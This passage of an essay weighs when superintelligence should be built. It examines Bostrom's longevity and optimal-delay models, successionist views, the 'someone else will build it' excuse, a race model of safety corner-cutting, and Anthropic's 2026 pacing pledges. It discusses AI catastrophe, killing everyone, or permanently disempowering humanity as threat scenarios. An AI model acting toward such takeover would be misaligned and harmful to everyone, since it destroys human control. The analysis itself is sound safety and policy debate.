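Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age. For L1, he assumes medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person lives 1,400 years on average. Since 40 / 1,400 is a little under 3%, launching raises life expectancy as long as p is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that L1 was 60, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also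 twice as good as present ones, the limit would be 67%.

We can also use the formula to work out how much extra life would make up for a given risk. The answer is a few months if p is 1% and a little over four years if p is 10%, much the same as for the farmer in Bangladesh. At 50%, L1 has to be 80 years, double the present figure. The gain needn't be certain. Suppose a successful launch might lead to 1,400-year lives but otherwise changes nothing. At a p of 10%, a 1 in 300 chance of the long lives would be enough to break even, and at 50%, a 1 in 34 chance would be enough.

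This argument is suspiciously easy. It depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years, and it isn't clear that people value a very long life in proportion to its length. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, yet that is the bet that breaks even in the model when p is 50% and L1 is 80. The 97% figure therefore comes from maximising average lifespan, which is not the same as choosing what a sensible person would choose. When a reader objected to the figure, Bostrom agreed that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on the strength of this model.

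### How long it pays to wait

Besides launching now or never launching, a developer could almost always wait until the system is safer. The question is then how many people would die during the wait.

The simplest calculation compares the lives lost during a delay with the lives saved by a safer launch. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of humanity. Suppose a successful launch would save everyone then alive, and let p be the probability that the launch fails. An immediate launch would have a 1 − p chance of saving the 0.76% who would die during a year's delay. Everyone else benefits from any reduction in p that the year of safety work achieves. Waiting another year therefore saves lives as long as p falls during that year by more than 0.0076 × (1 − p).

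For someone whose p is 10%, the threshold is 0.68 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile if a year of work lowers the risk to 9.3% or less. At 50% the threshold is 0.38 points. At 1% it is 0.75 points, which means removing three quarters of the risk in one year. A developer who honestly puts p at 1% therefore has a fair argument against delay on this count, but one who puts it at 10% has a poor argument unless they think a year of safety work would achieve almost nothing. In that case, it's fair to ask why they expect to launch safely at all.

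Bostrom's own timing model compares expected years of life rather than lives. The risk falls by a fixed percentage of itself each year, and the best moment to launch comes when another year of safety work would gain fewer years of life than ordinary deaths would cost. These are some of the delays that result:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 1% | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
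|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the entry, and the model's assumptions do give 31.4.)

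The optimal delay is longest when safety work makes slow progress. If progress is fast, a short wait removes most of the danger, and if there is no progress, people die during the wait and the risk stays the same. The table doesn't show how much risk remains at launch. On the model's assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19% if it falls by 10% a year, and to 69% if it falls by 1% a year.

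These thresholds depend on an assumption that overstates the harm of waiting. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die next year, more than three times the real number. Real deaths come mostly in old age, and a typical person alive today is about 30. If we put today's death rate into the same formula, the threshold for launching drops from 19% to about 6%. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to ten years or more for a starting risk of 20%, and from nothing to four or five years for a starting risk of 10%. So even if only living people count and they all want to live for 1,400 years, the case for rushing when the risk is 10% is weak.

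Bostrom adds three refinements. Discounting future years by 3% a year, as economists often do, lengthens the delays, because the distant centuries then matter less than the danger of dying soon. If the risk stayed at 50%, it would be best never to launch. Assuming that life after the launch is twice as good shortens the delays again, while counting each extra year of life for less than the one before lengthens them. With all three refinements, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a delay of 1.1 years, and a 50% risk justifies 8.4 years. In both cases the risk at launch would still be around one in five.

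His most useful refinement is that the pause should come after the system exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Safety should improve fastest then, because researchers can learn much more about a system once it exists. In one scenario the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and leaves a risk of about 10%. If the system is otherwise five years away, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it immediately if possible, pause for the same 1.3 years and then launch.

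The advice to go fast and pause later depends heavily on the developer being able to pause when the time comes. Bostrom notes that the leading developer's advantage is currently a few months at most, shorter than most of the pauses he favours. A developer that goes fast in order to pause later could easily end up not pausing. He also warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. Given all this, he doesn't draw any particular policy from the models.

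### Whose lives get longer

People of different ages have opposite interests, which an average can conceal. At 80, a person in a rich country has around a 5% chance of dying within the year. If p is 10%, a selfish 80-year-old should want to launch unless a year's delay would cut the risk by about 4.5 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide. She loses no lifespan by waiting a year, so if she is selfish she should prefer to wait as long as p is falling at all. She might be impatient for a better life, but she also has the most time to wait for it.

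This supports Joe Carlsmith's position in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold AI development back quite a lot, even though people alive today would get the benefits later. Since most people alive today are far from 80, many of them would be better off with some delay, even on purely selfish grounds, provided the delay makes AI safer. Carlsmith's own doubts are mostly about whether restraint would work in practice.

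Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. This assumes that they get the treatments. If medicines reached poor countries twenty years late, many of the people with the least time to wait would already be dead. One reader of the paper imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the launch would be worthwhile on average only if p, the probability that it kills everyone, were below about 1 in 80,000. This case is extreme, but it shows that the calculation requires a forecast of who would benefit. Bostrom says that how countries and individuals would share the gains is outside his scope.

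Superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer, either. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, half as many people would die during a delay, and at a p of 10%, delay would be justified if it lowered p by 0.34 points a year. Bostrom accepts the principle, saying that it might make sense to launch in 50 years if we became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%. But he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, and one reader called this an odd gap in a paper that models so much else in detail. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait, but that progress so far has been slow. Narrower AI tools might speed it up. A developer who cites cancer patients as the reason to build superintelligence ought to explain why those tools wouldn't help those patients nearly as much.

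The model also has only two outcomes, early death and long life, while catastrophe in the sense used here includes permanent disempowerment. If humanity lived comfortably for 1,400 years under machines it couldn't control, that would count as an almost complete success unless we gave those years a lower quality. Some futures could be worse than death. Another reader fears that people who controlled a superintelligence would keep everyone else in servitude with no escape. If there is a real chance of that, counting every failure as a quick death makes the gamble look better than it is.

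Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* is the angriest response, partly because he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced him. He objects that Bostrom's paper measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores what they want. He guesses that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey, but most people probably don't see their lives the way Bostrom models them. Telling them they're confused and launching the AI for their own good would be drastically paternalistic. Häggström also notes that the paper never mentions consent.

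Bostrom thinks people's concern for others roughly cancels out. Grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But this covers only affection among the living. Many people also want humanity to continue after them, and no opposite wish offsets that. When a reader raised this point, Bostrom said it belonged to an analysis of extinction risk that he had put off.

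Häggström calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without having to defend it. That seems too harsh on the models, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't hold, but it is a fairer criticism of the wording. Bostrom states flatly that building superintelligence is like surgery, when this follows only if nobody but the living counts. In the version on his website, he also writes that it is "clear" that people would live longer if someone developed superintelligence reasonably soon, while in the forum version he calls this only "plausible", which is the right word.

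### When future generations count

If a patient dies in surgery, his children live on, but a failed launch would also prevent every later generation from existing. Philosophers who leave those generations out usually argue that a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything. But this view implies that there is nothing regrettable about a world where everyone now alive is happy and infertile, and humanity ends with them. I think most people would find that world terribly sad, even if they couldn't name a victim.

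The delay calculation is easy to adjust. Suppose the future of humanity is worth k times as much as the lives of everyone now alive. A failed launch then destroys 1 + k times as much as before, while waiting still costs only the people who die in the meantime. Waiting another year pays as long as p falls by more than

0.0076 × (1 − p) / (1 + k).

If p is 10% and the future counts for nothing, a year's delay must reduce p by 0.68 percentage points to be worthwhile. That threshold falls to 0.34 points if all future people together matter as much as the people now alive (k = 1), and to 0.07 points if they matter nine times as much (k = 9). If each of the 10 million billion future people in Bostrom's conservative estimate counts as much as one of us, the threshold is about one part in 150 million. The case for patience doesn't depend on that last figure, because it is already strong at k = 9.

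Superintelligence might also protect later generations from other disasters, such as nuclear war or engineered plagues, which limits how long it is worth waiting. If those disasters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove that risk, then at a p of 10% it would be worth waiting only while p fell by more than about 0.09 percentage points a year, however large the future was. This is still a far weaker case for haste than the one based on present deaths. Bostrom acknowledges this, citing his own 2003 paper, which found that when later generations are counted, very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

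Another reader reran Bostrom's timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years, which cuts the risk at launch from 19% to around 6%. These people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Even on assumptions that favour haste, a modest concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer.

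In an exchange beneath the paper, Bostrom argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, and that they leave later generations with debt. His critic pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste, where planners look decades or centuries ahead. Both can be right, because the formula doesn't require future people to count equally. The critic also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning. Any of them might have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality, in which case we probably wouldn't be here.

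*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* offers a different defence of haste. It argues that we can't forecast the effects of a policy over billions of years, so we shouldn't accept large and concrete harms to living people in exchange for speculative benefits. That is a good reason to distrust detailed claims about the distant future, but it has less force against extinction, which is one of the few events whose long-term effect on humanity we do know. We don't know how much a given delay would reduce p, but the benefits of haste are speculative too, because the argument for saving today's patients relies on a forecast that a superintelligence will soon cure them.

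### Whether better minds should replace us

The case for succession is that the end of humanity would be acceptable if something better took its place. For people who hold this view, the disappearance of humans isn't a harm that longer lives have to outweigh, and it might even be progress.

The strongest argument for taking the risk starts from the widely shared belief that pain is bad and happiness good no matter who feels it. Skin colour doesn't make a being's suffering matter less, most of us now think that fur and feathers don't either, and it is hard to see why silicon would. Digital minds might feel more than we do, live far longer and exist in vastly greater numbers on the same energy, so a world full of them could contain much more happiness than ours. Humans also replaced earlier species without anyone thinking it a tragedy, and parents generally hope that their children will surpass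 them. If AIs are in some sense our children, insisting that humans stay in charge for ever seems like a parent refusing to give up control.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom developed part of this argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings who get much more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. But they don't recommend getting rid of people. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), they consider a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of the resources and humans get 0.01%. Given the size of the universe, that could make every human extremely rich, although it would presumably leave them little say over the rest.

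Others appeal to intelligence or evolution more than to happiness. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has said that succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it. Asked about extinction, he said it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back. Larry Page, a founder of Google and its former chief executive, reportedly told Elon Musk that machines ought to take our place, and described digital life as "natural and desirable", according to AI Frontiers. This argument is much weaker than the one from happiness. Even if a fitter species will replace us, that doesn't make it right, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't make murder right. And if succession were inevitable, nobody would need to hasten it.

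It's hard to tell how common these beliefs are among builders. An essay in AI Frontiers cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that another 5% would give way to a fitter species. These are one person's impressions, and they're difficult to check because people may hide such views. The essay also infers that utilitarians have great influence at AI companies, partly from friendships, marriages and links to the effective altruism movement. That's weak evidence for what anyone believes about extinction, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

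AI Frontiers mainly criticizes impartiality, the utilitarian principle that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. Critics of utilitarianism have long imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much pleasure from resources that utilitarianism would require us to give it everything and starve. Sentient AIs could be real utility monsters. AI Frontiers also describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control, but utilitarians inside a company release powerful AIs anyway because they think these would govern better. They could do this without wanting human extinction, as long as they thought the risk was worth taking. Someone who saw human control as a huge loss of future happiness might easily think so.

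As an alternative, the essay proposes "Eigenism", the view that you should care about others in proportion to how closely connected you are to them. This fits how parents feel about their children, and it would let humans put humanity first while still giving AIs some consideration. But an engineer in California is more closely connected to her colleagues, and perhaps to the AI model she works with every day, than to a farmer in Bangladesh. Eigenism would therefore let her discount the farmer's life, which is the opposite of what critics of AI companies want.

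The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a better defence of partiality in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude, after fair consideration, that the universe would be better off without us. He thought the proper response to a human who agreed to help them would be to ask which side that person was on. On his view, loyalty to humanity comes from the fact that our values are human values, and we have no neutral standpoint outside them from which to decide that we shouldn't exist. This loyalty doesn't depend on a claim that humans are superior, whereas racism depends on a false claim about races. A successionist could reply that tribes have defended their treatment of outsiders in much the same way. But loyalty needn't license cruelty. A mother may save her own child from a fire before two strangers' children, but she may not kill the strangers'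 children to pay for her child's schooling. Likewise, humans could owe AIs decent treatment without being obliged to give up the planet to them.

Even a strictly impartial person should be wary of letting AI replace humanity through a reckless launch. Nobody knows whether AIs can feel anything, and if they can't, replacing humans with them would end happiness on Earth. A system that killed everyone because its makers had failed to control it is also unlikely to be morally better than humans, and its goals might not include creating happy minds. If the aim is a happy future that lasts billions of years, waiting a few decades to get it right would sacrifice almost none of it.

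A builder can't comfortably defend haste by citing the 170,000 people who die each day and also defend the risk by citing the value of the AIs who might replace us. The first argument is strongest when only living people count, which excludes those AIs because they don't exist yet. If future minds count too, the case for haste largely disappears.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and a critic of much of this literature, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The process can be horrible, if a disaster kills billions, or gentle, if people choose to have fewer children until no one is left. Either way, the resulting state is a world without humans, and people disagree about whether that is bad in itself. Torres is sympathetic to the view that it isn't, and that the wrongness of extinction depends entirely on how it comes about.

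Successionists mostly defend the resulting state, by describing the splendid minds who would follow us, while most of the insiders quoted earlier are worried about the process of getting there. Hubinger's 10% is a chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, including people who would much rather live, and a better world afterwards would be no use to them. Someone could agree with Sutton that a universe of AIs might be wonderful, and with Torres that an empty Earth harms nobody, and still think it monstrous to kill eight billion people to get there. The distinction helps less with disempowerment, which could happen peacefully and leave people alive. The objection then has to be that the survivors and their children would have lost the power to choose a different future.

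## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Many people who build frontier AI agree that a careful world would wait. They go ahead because they expect that if they stopped, somebody worse would build superintelligence instead. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. If we don't build superintelligence, someone else will, at about the same time.
2. Catastrophe is at least as likely if they build it as if we do.
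3. If our building it doesn't make catastrophe more likely, the danger can't make it wrong for us to build it.
4. So the danger doesn't make it wrong for us to build it.

Steps 1 and 2 are forecasts that could be true of one developer and false of another. Step 3 is a moral claim, and it would excuse many things that hardly anyone wants to excuse.

### The difference one developer makes

Let d be the probability of catastrophe if a developer builds the AI minus the probability if it abstains. Building makes catastrophe more likely if d is positive and less likely if d is negative.

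Suppose some worried researchers are considering founding a company. Without it, the risk is 20%. Their safety work would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, because rivals would copy it, but another strong competitor would also make everyone hurry, which would add 3 points. The risk with the company is then 21%, so d is +1 point. Across 8 billion people, that is 80 million more expected deaths, so the researchers should not found the company.

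The conclusion reverses if the safety work removes 4 points instead of 2, or if the competition adds 1 point instead of 3. Either way, the risk with the company falls to 19%, and staying out would result in 80 million more expected deaths. Nobody can estimate these effects to within a point or two. If the safety work might remove anything from 0 to 4 points and the competition might add anything from 1 to 5, with every value equally likely, d is still +1 on average, but the company has a 28% chance of making the world safer. Founders who like the idea of having a company will find it easy to believe that theirs would do so.

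Founders are also subject to a selection effect that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups consider founding such a company, the true d is +1 for each, and their estimates are typically off by 2 points. Each group has about a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that d is negative. If their errors are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one group goes ahead. So a founder who estimates that d is slightly negative should ask why others with the same evidence stayed out.

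In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that, by building carefully, it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His account of the recruits is some evidence that the safety benefit is real, but it can't show that the benefit exceeds the harm from extra speed.

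Carlsmith feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he adds that one has to consider what its staff would be doing instead. Its safety researchers could still work elsewhere. If half of the 2 points of safety work in the example would have happened without the company, it gets credit for only 1 point, and d rises to +2.

The calculation is different for a company that already exists. By the time it considers closing, its rivals may have raised the money and hired the people they needed to keep up with it. Closing might then undo only 1 of the 3 percentage points of risk that its competition added, while adding back the 2 points that its safety work removed. The risk would rise from 21% to 22%, so the company should carry on, even though its founders should never have started it. This may well be correct, but it's an uncomfortable position, because the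 company helped to create the race that now justifies its staying open.

It could also close with a public warning. If that warning frightened governments into action that removed another 2 points, the risk would fall to 20%, and closing would be right after all. In November 2026 Scott Alexander criticised this strategy, which he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that without one, our survival depends on having careful people inside the companies. Mowshowitz agrees that it would hurt if they all left, but thinks a few departures could still help, because people raise the alarm when they quit and say why.

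Much of their disagreement is about how much good a careful developer can do. Alexander thinks a really good effort without a pause has at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one country or company to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Habryka is right, the safety work removes very little risk, so a little extra competition is enough to make d positive.

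Step 1 can also fail because a refusal may change when superintelligence is built. When safety work is lowering the risk quickly enough, even a short delay prevents more deaths than it causes. A developer whose refusal delayed superintelligence by only a few weeks could therefore achieve something, even if someone else was certain to build it eventually.

### Why "it would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse

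If d is zero, step 3 implies that the danger gives the developer no reason to hold back. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, where each bandit eats a different villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty. Each lunch is a bowl of a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

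Glover concluded that we have to count each person's share of a harm even when it is too small to notice. Suppose ten companies each add half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Each can call its contribution negligible, because half a point is within the error of anyone's estimate. Together, however, they add 5 points, or 400 million expected deaths.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed people whose acts seem to make no difference. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, it would excuse both of them, and nobody would have done anything wrong. Parfit answered that an act that does no harm by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He defined the group who together cause the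 harm as the smallest group of people who, if they had all acted differently, would have left the victim unharmed. This includes both gunmen and excludes any bystanders.

Parfit treated a harder case in the same way. A thousand torturers each press a button that raises the current in a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together, the increases leave the victims in agony, and he thought it obvious that the torturers act wrongly.

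If two companies launched equally dangerous systems on the same day, they would be in the gunmen's position. A developer might object that this tells it only how to describe a disaster it can't prevent, since everyone dies whether or not it launches. That would be true if we used morality only to lower the death toll, but we also use it to decide who wronged whom. A man who takes an unlocked bicycle from a street where unlocked bicycles always disappear by nightfall leaves the owner no worse off, but he is still a thief, because the next thief's intentions don't give him permission. In the same way, a rival's willingness to endanger the farmer in Bangladesh doesn't cancel her claim against the developer that does it.

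The excuse is much better when d is negative. Imagine that a drunk man is about to drive a minibus full of people over a mountain pass, and nobody can stop him. A sober passenger who has never passed a driving test takes the wheel. She endangers everyone on the bus, but less than he would have, and it's hard to see what complaint they could have. The farmer likewise couldn't reasonably reject a rule that let a developer cut her risk from 20% to 19%, though she could insist that someone else check the figures.

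So step 3 is wrong as it stands. Saying that a developer makes no difference is a weak defence, but saying that it makes people safer is potentially a strong one. In practice, though, the strong defence depends on the sign of d, which might easily be the opposite of what the defence needs.

### How a race makes everyone less careful

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of the competitive effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum, m, and then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (perfect safety). Care slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its care, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its system is safe, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 causes a disaster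 30% of the time.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team values a rival's safe victory no more than a disaster. Each team chooses the level of care that serves it best, given what the others choose. Taking less care makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if it does.

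If there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each team's care settles at

m / (n × e),

or at 1 if that comes to more than 1. More teams therefore mean less care.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, only the gap between the two best teams matters. To overtake a leader whose care is s, the second team has to reduce its own care to just below s minus the gap. By winning it gets s minus the gap, and by losing it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking pays as soon as e × s is larger than the gap, so the leader can't afford a level of care above

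gap / e.

With enmity at its maximum, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | m = 1, nobody knows the skills | m = 1, everyone knows | m = 2, nobody knows the skills | m = 2, everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 82% |

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, adding teams raises the risk of disaster in every case they compare. They were more surprised that information raises it too. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead, whereas teams with no information can't react to a narrow gap. The risk is lower when skill counts for more, because a skilled team can then take precautions and still stay ahead. With or without information, halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk as much as doubling the weight of skill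 does.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner, no laws, no agreements, and that being careful always slows a team down. Amodei's Race to the Top conflicts with that last assumption, because a company that attracts better staff by being careful may lose little speed or even gain some. He accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". The model's most useful lesson for the argument is that every new entrant becomes the "someone else" the other teams worry about, so a developer can raise the risk by joining them even if it is exactly as careful as they are.

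The result about information concerns knowledge of who is ahead, so it does not count against letting outsiders inspect AI companies. If inspectors confirmed that a rival had slowed down, it would be safer for the others to slow down too, a possibility the model does not include.

### What Carlsmith's version allows

Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence are serious but don't currently justify the risk of developing it. He suspects this holds even for a completely selfish person, who would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods. In his view, the only viable justification for developing it now is that somebody else might build it instead.

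He adds that people can misuse this justification, and gives the example of someone who says that others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action". This person may be right about the others, but is building because they want to take part, and would presumably still want to if every rival stopped.

A more serious objection compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither competed. Some decision theorists think you should cooperate if the other side reasons as you do, because its choice will tend to match yours. On this view, Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow, and stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices won't match Anthropic's, so if Anthropic stopped for this reason,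 they wouldn't stop too.

His reply succeeds against developers who really would charge ahead, but it doesn't cover rivals who say they would slow down if the others did. It's also doubtful that people who fear catastrophe are in a prisoner's dilemma. If her rivals have all stopped, someone who puts p at 20% gains little by racing on alone and risking her own family's lives. She would rather stop too, but she needs confidence that the others have stopped, which inspection can provide.

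Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race whatever its rivals do, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He doesn't say that it should stop on its own now.

### What a sincere builder has to do

The passenger driving the minibus has an excuse only as long as the drunk man would otherwise be driving. If the police close the road, she has to stop. If she has a phone, she ought to call them, because she can't claim that nobody was there to stop him when she could have called for help.

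If a developer builds only because others will, an enforced agreement that no developer goes past a given level of capability would remove its reason for building. The developer therefore has to join such an agreement when one is available. It also has to help bring one about, since it is relying on the absence of an agreement that it has some power to create. It needn't accept every proposal, since one that bound only the careful developers might raise the risk, but it should say in advance which terms it would accept. A developer who does none of this is probably building for some other reason.

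Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is the best test of this argument, because the company has relied on it so openly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

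This is consistent with the argument. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do would bind Anthropic even when stopping raised the total risk. But the old pledge also gave any rival that was thinking of stopping some reason to expect company. A sincere builder who withdrew it would put a conditional promise in its place. (OpenAI's charter of 2018 contained one of a different kind, to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that got close first and help it instead.)

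In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that Anthropic's pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as a pledge that "never has to be kept". Conditional promises can be useful, since arms control treaties consist of them. But if the condition literally covers every rival, a single reckless company releases all the others, so it would be better to name the few developers whose agreement would be enough.

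In late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Fortune (2026) reported. The letter says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Signing required little of them, because the letter commits nobody to using those tools. But it still weakens step 1, because a developer can hardly claim that its main rivals would never slow down when their chief scientists have publicly asked for a way to do it.

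In September, Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. He estimated the chance of very dark scenarios at 10–25%, so such a reduction would justify the wait even if only people alive today counted. In that case, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points.

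Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them from the public would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because companies use their newest models internally to build the next ones. The governments were less keen. Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

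In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. This is a good reason for somebody else to set the pace, though it doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere.

Anthropic's requests to Congress are more telling than its public statements. A draft federal bill that it circulated around the time of the essay contained nothing on pacing. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team explained that the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law. Mowshowitz answers there that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it wants. On 30 November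 Amodei made up for much of the bill's omission by calling for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and would let an agency extend the wait.

He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over a hundred more.

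Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original training date or can check the new one. It concedes that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The outside evaluators could settle such doubts if they had the access the company promised, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them all of it.

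In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He calculates that if an AI nobody can stop is six model generations away, the policy would delay it by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, but Amodei won't adopt them unless his competitors do. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, unconditionally.

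Amodei could reply that a delay by one company postpones nothing if a rival builds the same AI by the same date. But he has also said that a leading company accelerates the field. If that's true, some of the field should slow down when the leader does, so a longer wait by Anthropic alone would give everyone at least a little more time. The value of d also depends on guesses about how much time that would be and how much influence Anthropic would lose.

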